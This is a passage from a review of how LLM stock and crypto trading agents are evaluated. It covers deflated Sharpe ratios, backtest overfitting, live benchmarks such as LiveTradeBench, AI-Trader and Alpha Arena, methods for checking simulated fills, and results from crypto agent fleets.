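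### The deflated Sharpe ratio

To correct a winner's score for this kind of luck, Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compare it with the expected best of *N* worthless attempts instead of with zero. Using Sharpe ratios per day and *T* days of returns, the formula is

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (*SR* − *SR*₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − skewness × *SR* + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × *SR*²) )

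*SR*₀ is the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means the winner did exactly as well as expected from luck, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Skewness and kurtosis describe the shape of the distribution of returns. A strategy with many small gains and a few large losses has negative skewness, which increases the denominator and makes a high Sharpe ratio less convincing.

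For an agent with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 5 over 50 days of normally distributed returns, the formula gives 0.98 if the agent was the only one tested, but about 0.6 if it was the best of 21.

Correcting for the number of earlier trials can greatly raise the Sharpe ratio a strategy needs to show skill. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counts 545 trials that preceded its 139-day evaluation. One of its strategies would have needed a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, to match the best result expected by chance from 545 trials of strategies with no skill. None of its strategies came close. Using all 545 trials may make the correction too strict, because most of them measured something other than a Sharpe ratio.

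The formula works only if researchers count their attempts honestly. A builder who tries 40 prompts and reports one can enter *N* = 1, and nobody else can detect the omission. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes *N* from a record, kept by the software, of every distinct strategy it evaluates, including each refinement, rather than from the researcher's memory.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

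Another approach is to check whether the version that does best on one part of the data also does well on the rest. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines that probability as the chance that the version selected on one part ranks below the median on the rest.

To estimate how often the best version in one sample ranks below the median in another, researchers line up the daily returns of every version and divide the period into an even number of blocks. With four blocks, there are six ways to choose two for selection and leave two for checking. For each split, they find the version that performed best in the selection blocks and look up its rank in the checking blocks. If the winner ranks below the median in three of the six splits, the estimate is 50%, about what pure noise would produce. In practice, researchers use more blocks, which gives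 many more splits.

The method uses all the data for both purposes, whereas an ordinary hold-out test sets part of it aside. The paper cites advice not to use hold-out tests with fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly.

A low probability of overfitting still doesn't prove skill. In a market that rises throughout, the agent holding the most stock will tend to win in both halves of the data. It would pass the test because its exposure persists, so researchers should remove factor exposure here too.

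Longer tests are a simpler check. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites an earlier review in which trading agents beat their strongest baselines by 15% to 30% in yearly return, but each agent was tested only once, over a short period with arbitrary dates. The FINSABER study then tested such strategies over 20 years and more than 100 stocks, and the advantages largely disappeared. The strategies held too little stock in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones. Most of those years came before the models' training cutoffs, so any memory of them should have helped the strategies.

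### Would stronger models do better?

Wang tested small and mid-size models, so the largest ones might trade better. KTD-FIN partly addresses this possibility because it included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their selection scores were +0.2, −14.9 and −38.5, and there was no sign that the leading American models picked stocks better than the rest. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* also cites AI-Trader, a live benchmark in which general intelligence did not translate into trading skill.

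Neither rta-bench-1 nor KTD-FIN tested the strongest models of late 2026, and models have improved so quickly that results from the previous generation are weak evidence about them. The tests could also have missed real skill in an individual model. Sonnet 4.6 had an average alpha of 1.6% over Wang's three periods, with one masked run in each. The standard error was roughly 4 points, so the result is consistent with both no skill and an alpha that would be excellent for a fund manager.

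A stronger model might gain little in rta-bench-1 because the benchmark's prompts may contain almost nothing that predicts returns. Wang tested each feature separately and found none with a significant relation to the next week's return. A stronger model could find a useful combination of features, but it would be competing with professional investors who have the same public data.

An agent could gain more by finding information that the prompt leaves out. Wang's agents replied once per decision, without tools, long-term memory or data of their own. Neither benchmark shows how well an agent would pick stocks if it could search company filings, run its own analysis and check its forecasts.

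## Live paper trading and real-money trials

An agent can't safely search the open web in a replay of past prices, because it might find an article about what happened next. In live trading no such article exists yet, so researchers don't have to filter headlines by timestamp or hide company names. News also arrives as late as it would for a real investor. Two people checked the daily news summaries in the live benchmark from *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) and found that some contained articles a day or two old because the news service was slow.

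Each trading day happens only once, so researchers can't repeat a live test or recover days lost to a bug. To see how the same agent would have done with doubled fees, they have to replay recorded data, which a newer model may have seen in training.

### Three benchmarks on live prices

Yu and colleagues ran LiveTradeBench in the same months as Qian and colleagues ran their benchmark, Agent Market Arena. A third test, described by Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Trader*, followed in October. All three also covered other markets, but these are their equity tests:

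| | LiveTradeBench | Agent Market Arena | AI-Trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 18 August to 24 October | 1 August to 30 September | 1 October to 7 November |
| Models | 21 | 5, each in four agent designs | 6 |
| Stocks | 15 large US companies | Tesla and BioMarin | Nasdaq 100 and Shanghai's SSE 50 |
| Decisions | Daily | Daily | Hourly in the US, daily in China |
| Trading costs | None | None in the return formula | None in the description of the trading tool |

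In LiveTradeBench, all 21 models made money on stocks, with returns from 1.8% for a Qwen model to 6.3% for GPT-4.1. The results table includes no passive portfolio, so it doesn't show whether any model beat the market. A model's score on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, had almost no relation to its return (rank correlation 0.05).

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out fees and spreads may overstate returns, especially for agents that rebalance often. The omission could easily change the ranking, because neighboring models were only 0.22 percentage points apart on average. At 5 basis points per dollar traded, an agent that replaced a fifth of its portfolio every day would have paid about 1% in trading costs over the 50 days.

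The benchmark's evidence that late decisions do worse is also weaker for stocks than it first appears. A two-day delay raised the average stock return by 0.03%. Longer delays reduced it, but the published formula drops 2*k* days from the calculation when the delay is *k* days, so the result for a 16-day delay covers only 18 of the 50 days. Every agent made money in this period, so leaving out 32 days would normally lower the total return even if the delay did no harm.

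In **Agent Market Arena**, the agent replies each day with buy, sell or hold for one asset. The simulator multiplies the day's price change by 1, −1 or 0, so "sell" means betting on a fall. An agent that switched between buying and selling every day would trade twice its account's value each time. At 5 basis points per dollar traded, that would cost about 4.2% over the 42 trading days.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently outperform buying and holding, but their results for Tesla contradict this. The stock rose 46.9%, more than any of the 20 combinations of model and agent design gained. The best, a single-agent design running GPT-4.1, gained 40.8%, though with a slightly higher Sharpe ratio than the stock. BioMarin fell 6.9%, and 16 of the 20 combinations beat it. Agents that often stay out of a stock, or bet against it, will tend to do worse than the stock when it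 rises and better when it falls.

The formula may have put the agents at an unfair disadvantage in the comparison with Tesla. According to the instructions, "hold" keeps the current position, but the formula counts it as earning nothing. An agent that bought Tesla on the first day and then replied "hold" for two months would be credited with only one day's return.

Qian and colleagues also conclude that an agent's design matters more than its model. One of the four designs, HedgeFundAgent, produced identical returns with all five models on all four assets, including a loss of 29.15% on Tesla. They attribute this consistency to how it combines the signals of many sub-agents. But identical returns would require all five models to lead to the same decision on every day that affected the result, so an error in the software or the table is also possible. The evidence for their conclusion is weaker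 if HedgeFundAgent is excluded.

In AI-Trader, Fan and colleagues gave their agents only prices, current holdings and a set of tools, including web search. On US stocks, MiniMax-M2 gained 9.6%, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 8.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 3.1%, compared with 1.9% for a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100. GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not beat the fund. In China, none of the six models matched the index's 1.7% gain.

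The trading tool enforces cash limits and China's 100-share lots, but there is no mention of fees or slippage in its description. Claude averaged six trades a day, or about 168 over the 28 US trading days. If the average trade was a tenth of the account, trading costs of 7.4 basis points (0.074%) of the value of each trade would have erased its lead over the fund. MiniMax-M2 traded less and led by more, so on the same assumption it would have taken costs of 78 basis points to erase its lead. But that lead was 7.7 percentage points, and its portfolio was volatile enough that a swing of 8 or 9 points over 28 days would not be unusual.

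DeepSeek-V3.1 performed differently in the two benchmarks that were running on 10 October 2025, when stocks fell sharply after President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods. In AI-Trader, it found the threat through a web search, cut its technology stocks from about 99% of the account to 70%, and avoided much of the fall. Fan and colleagues present this as sound reasoning. In LiveTradeBench, it was among the worst performers that day. It could trade only once a day there and had no open web search, which may explain the difference. Over the whole test, it ranked second of six in AI-Trader and 16th of 21 in LiveTradeBench.

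### How a broker's paper account fills an order

Many brokers offer a paper account, which accepts orders like a real one but never sends them to an exchange. The broker's software typically checks the balance, looks up the current quote and records a fill at the best available price. For a limit order, it must also estimate the order's place in the queue. The exact rules differ between brokers.

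These fills reflect the real spread and delay, because the quote keeps moving while the order travels to the broker. They leave out market impact, since no other trader sees the order and it removes no shares from the order book. In the order book from the first section, only 200 shares were on offer at $100.02. A paper account that ignores the number on offer would fill the agent's whole 500-share order at that price, for $50,010, while a real market order would have cost $50,019.

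### Four weeks on a paper account

Qu and Chen connected CLQT to such an account from 15 June to 10 July 2026, for 18 valid trading days. Six models each ran in two modes. In "structured" mode, six roles such as analyst and risk officer followed fixed steps, while in "autonomous" mode a single agent decided which tools to use. Each of the 12 versions managed $1 million in its own books. It made its decision before the market opened and sent only the day's changes to the broker at the open. The software closed all positions in the shared account every evening, so overnight holdings existed only in the books.

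Qu and Chen could use the fills to check the commission and spread in their default cost model, but not the market impact formula. The broker's flat commission was lower than the model's charge for orders of $200,000 or more.

Market impact may be the largest part of the cost. For a $200,000 order in a stock with 2% daily volatility and $1 billion traded a day, the square-root rule with *Y* = 1 gives an impact of 2.8 bp, while the spread and commission in CLQT's default setting add up to 2.5 bp. The checks therefore support the model for small orders in heavily traded stocks, where impact is negligible, but don't test its estimate for large orders.

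Qu and Chen don't report returns for the four weeks, which they consider indicative at best. Their comparison with the index comes from the year-long backtest of five other models. Of the ten combinations of model and mode, only DeepSeek in structured mode beat the S&P 500 fund on average, gaining 28.6% against 27%. Qu and Chen attribute the others' lower returns to caution. Their reference agent had about the same Sharpe ratio as the fund, and its maximum drawdown was 4.1%, against the fund's 8.9%. Holding a little cash alongside the fund would not have halved the drawdown, so the agent's choice of stocks or timing must have helped, at least in that year.

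The paper track was more useful for finding faults in the software. In autonomous mode, Gemini 3.5 Flash left its portfolio unchanged on 9 of the 18 days and MiniMax-M3 on 8. In the first week, both traded on the first day and then stopped. According to the logs, Gemini had used up its allowance of tool calls before submitting an allocation, and MiniMax had sent replies the software couldn't read. In both cases the software kept the old portfolio without reporting an error, so the failures looked like decisions not to trade.

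Before the thirteenth day, Qu and Chen changed the software to retry failed decisions and tell the model what had gone wrong. Neither model missed a day after that. They could have restarted a replay after fixing the fault, but the record of this live trial combines 12 days under the old rules with six under the new ones. They also changed several things at once and didn't run the old version alongside for comparison, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change.

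### Do agents trade on their own analysis?

Qu and Chen also tested whether an agent's trades follow from its written analysis, using two scores between 0 and 1. The agreement score is the share of proposed trades that go in the direction suggested by the stock's momentum, earnings surprise and news. For the judge score, another language model reads the analysis and rates from 1 to 5 how well the chosen portfolio follows from it.

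| | Agreement | Judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | 0.58 | 0.28 | +0.30 |
| Paper account | 0.63 | 0.40 | +0.23 |

The size of the gap means little by itself because the two scores measure different things. An agent trading at random would score about 0.5 on agreement, but the judge's scale has no such natural midpoint. Qu and Chen warn against treating the gap as a calibrated effect.

The low judge scores are more informative, and the judge's comments explain them. In one case, the analysis called for less Tesla stock, but the agent raised its weight by 1.7 points. In another, Caterpillar had a strongly positive signal and Linde a strongly negative one, but both received about 7% of the portfolio. The model isn't responsible for every mismatch, because the judge evaluates the portfolio after an optimiser and position limits have changed it, and these can narrow the differences between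 the model's original portfolio weights.

The result doesn't seem to depend on one judge. The backtest and the paper track used different judges, and when the second judge rescored the backtest, the gap was +0.27. One of the researchers also rated 50 rounds without seeing the judge's scores, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with the judge's. A written explanation is therefore poor evidence of why an agent holds a stock, which matters to investors who plan to supervise an agent by reading its reasons.

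### Comparing simulated and actual fills order by order

A simulator can produce the right total return with the wrong fills if its errors cancel. Comparing returns is also a noisy test. Qu and Chen suggest treating a backtest as suspect if its Sharpe ratio exceeds the live one by more than about 0.2 over the same period, but their own repeated backtests typically varied by 0.42. Individual orders provide much more information:

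1. When the agent decides, save the time, the quote it saw, and the order's side, size and type.
2. When the order reaches the broker, save the best bid and ask, and the number of shares at each price if the data feed includes it.
3. Save the time, price, quantity and fee of every partial fill, and record any shares that never filled.
4. Give the simulator the same order at the same arrival time. Fix its settings beforehand and keep the actual fill hidden from it.
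5. Calculate the price error for each order, and compare the fees and the number of shares filled separately.
6. Group the errors by order size, spread and time of day. Adjust the simulator on half of the trading days and test it on the other half.

For a purchase, the price error in basis points is

error = 10,000 × (actual price − simulated price) / midpoint on arrival

and for a sale the sign is reversed. A positive error means that the simulator was too generous. If it filled the 500-share order at an average of $100.038 and the broker reported $100.050, the error is 1.2 bp.

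The number of shares filled has to be compared separately from the price, because price error doesn't measure missed fills. Suppose the simulator fills a limit order to buy 200 shares at $99.98, while the real order gets only 100 shares at that price. The price error is zero, but if the stock then rises by a dollar, the simulated account's value is $100 too high.

Pairing each actual fill with a simulated one also removes most of the noise, because both start from the same quote and market movements before the order arrives cancel out. Costs in the Citigroup sample had a standard deviation of perhaps 22 bp, so measuring their average with a standard error of 0.5 bp would take about 2,000 orders. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 3 bp, 36 orders are enough for the same precision.

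A paper account is a cheap way to test the recording software, the fees and the delay. Testing market impact requires real orders of different sizes, and the researchers should choose the sizes at random. If the agent chooses them, it may place its largest orders when news is already moving the price.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known test with real money began in cryptocurrency. In Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the company explains that it gave each model $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto derivatives exchange, using only numerical data and without human help. The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Two news reports, Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, give different results for the four losing models:

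| Model | Profit or loss, Benzinga | Profit or loss, ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 | +$2,231 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 | −$4,201 |
| Grok | −$4,531 | −$5,792 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 | −$4,555 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 | −$5,874 |
| All six | −$16,829 | −$17,702 |

ForkLog took its balances from Nof1's founder and noted that the contest's website showed even lower ones. The reports may have used figures from different times, but they name the same two winners and give a combined loss of 28% to 30%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also reports that ChatGPT lost 63% and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok bet on falling prices more often than the other models.

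None of these reports gives the total fees paid. Nof1 told Benzinga that trading costs dominated the results of early runs, in which agents traded too often and fees erased their small gains. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude 38, so the same fee schedule would have affected them very differently.

The second season, called 1.5, was the $320,000 equity contest described in the first section. Each model had four accounts. According to *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a school science-fair project that used data from the contest, the official contest began on 20 November after about a week of testing. It ended on 3 December. The podcast Limitless said most of the losses were large enough to get a human portfolio manager fired.

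The winner was Grok 4.20, which Nof1 had listed as a "mystery model" and identified only later. The website Aigazine reported that the model's best account finished at $14,673, a gain of 46.7%, while another Aigazine article gave the model's return as 12.11%. If the second figure is the average of its four accounts, the other three gained an average of only about 0.6%, and nearly all of the model's profit came from one account over two weeks.

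According to the science-fair project, Alpha Arena displayed each model's transaction history, so researchers could recover at least some fills. To check a simulator against those fills, they would also need the quote at the moment each order arrived. If the models traded tokens instead of shares, the fills couldn't validate a stock-market simulator. The contest summaries contain only balances and trade counts, which are not enough to distinguish bad stock picks from expensive fills.

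### Two fleets of crypto agents

The longest record of agents in everyday use also comes from crypto. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes two fleets that DX Research Group ran between February and August 2026, with a break of more than two months between them. Users set their agent's risk level and trading frequency with sliders and wrote instructions, and the agents chose the trades.

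The 3,505 user-funded agents mentioned in the first section all ran the same Qwen model and traded 12 joke tokens. Every trade cost 2.3%, so a token had to rise 4.8% between purchase and sale for an agent to break even. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit, and the median account lost about half its money. Users still withdrew 92% of the currency they had deposited in total, so the larger accounts or a few big winners must have done much better than the median.

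The fee also affected the agents' behaviour through the prompt. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving one sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, with the same wording and model, raised the share of the agents' written reasoning that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. In earlier versions, the fee was the main reason for 32.5% of the decisions not to trade. Results from a benchmark that includes costs in the prompt therefore also depend on where in the prompt the costs appear.

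Software outside the model rejected orders that exceeded limits on size or slippage. Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of the orders that passed these checks went through. That figure leaves out the rejected orders and doesn't measure how good the prices were.

The second fleet, a few hundred user-created agents, began trading on Hyperliquid in June. They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a price without an expiry date. Most accounts used simulated money. The simulator filled their orders at the live price without slippage, charged no financing, and let losing positions stay open longer than the real exchange would. Only six users had placed real-money orders, which accounted for 5,035 fills.

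Even on these generous terms, the agents together lost $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July, with a fee of 5.5 bp on each side. They would have lost $148,000 with no fee, so fees account for about a third of the loss. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a comparable sample of the exchange's human traders.

The agents also ignored risk when choosing how much to borrow. The typical position was five times the money behind it, whether the market had been calm or volatile over the previous day. In 3.2% of the 6,400 closed positions, losses used up so much of the collateral that the simulator forcibly closed the position. These positions accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. The researchers recalculated every position with an automatic exit at a 2% loss or a 4% gain, which improved the average result by 39 basis points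 but didn't make the fleet profitable.

In June, the researchers took 416 real situations from seven days of the second fleet's records and gave each to three models, Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7. They scored each choice by how far it fell short of the best action in hindsight. The average shortfalls ranged from 263.3 to 264.4 basis points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

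Some models may still trade better than others. The best action in hindsight depends on price moves that nobody could have predicted, so most of the 264 bp was probably the same for every model. A test of only seven days could also easily have missed a real difference of a few basis points per decision.

In a version of the test that forced the models to trade, Claude changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of situations when asked again, while the two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. All three chose about as well as chance, so the less consistent models did no worse. The 416 decisions cost $203.61 with Claude and $8.25 with the cheaper Qwen model.

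### What carries over from crypto to equities

Lessons about prompts and software are the most likely to apply to stock trading, because stock-trading agents use the same kind of model. In the second fleet, the prompt listed the three assets that had risen most, and agents picked the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed. A stock benchmark that shows only a selection of headlines or top performers could influence its agents' choices in the same way. Researchers can easily test this by changing the order of the list.

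The fleet also showed how much results can differ by chance. Two groups of agents with identical prompts ended about $3,500 apart. In one pair of otherwise identical agents that started 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other gained $21. These dollar amounts don't transfer to live equity tests, so an equity test needs its own duplicate agents to measure how much results vary by chance.

The size of the losses doesn't carry over to stock trading. A fee of 2.3% is 46 times the 5 bp that several stock simulators charge, and joke tokens are far more volatile than shares in large companies. Borrowing also raises fees relative to the agent's own money. At 5.5 bp a side, opening and closing a position worth five times that money costs 55 bp of it, compared with 11 bp for an agent that buys stocks with its own cash. An agent that doesn't borrow also can't lose its holdings in a forced sale.

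Automatic exits may help less with stocks than with crypto. Crypto trades around the clock, so an order to sell at a 2% loss can usually fill near that level. A stock can close at $100 and open at $92 after the company reports bad results in the evening, and an order to sell at $98 then fills at about $92.
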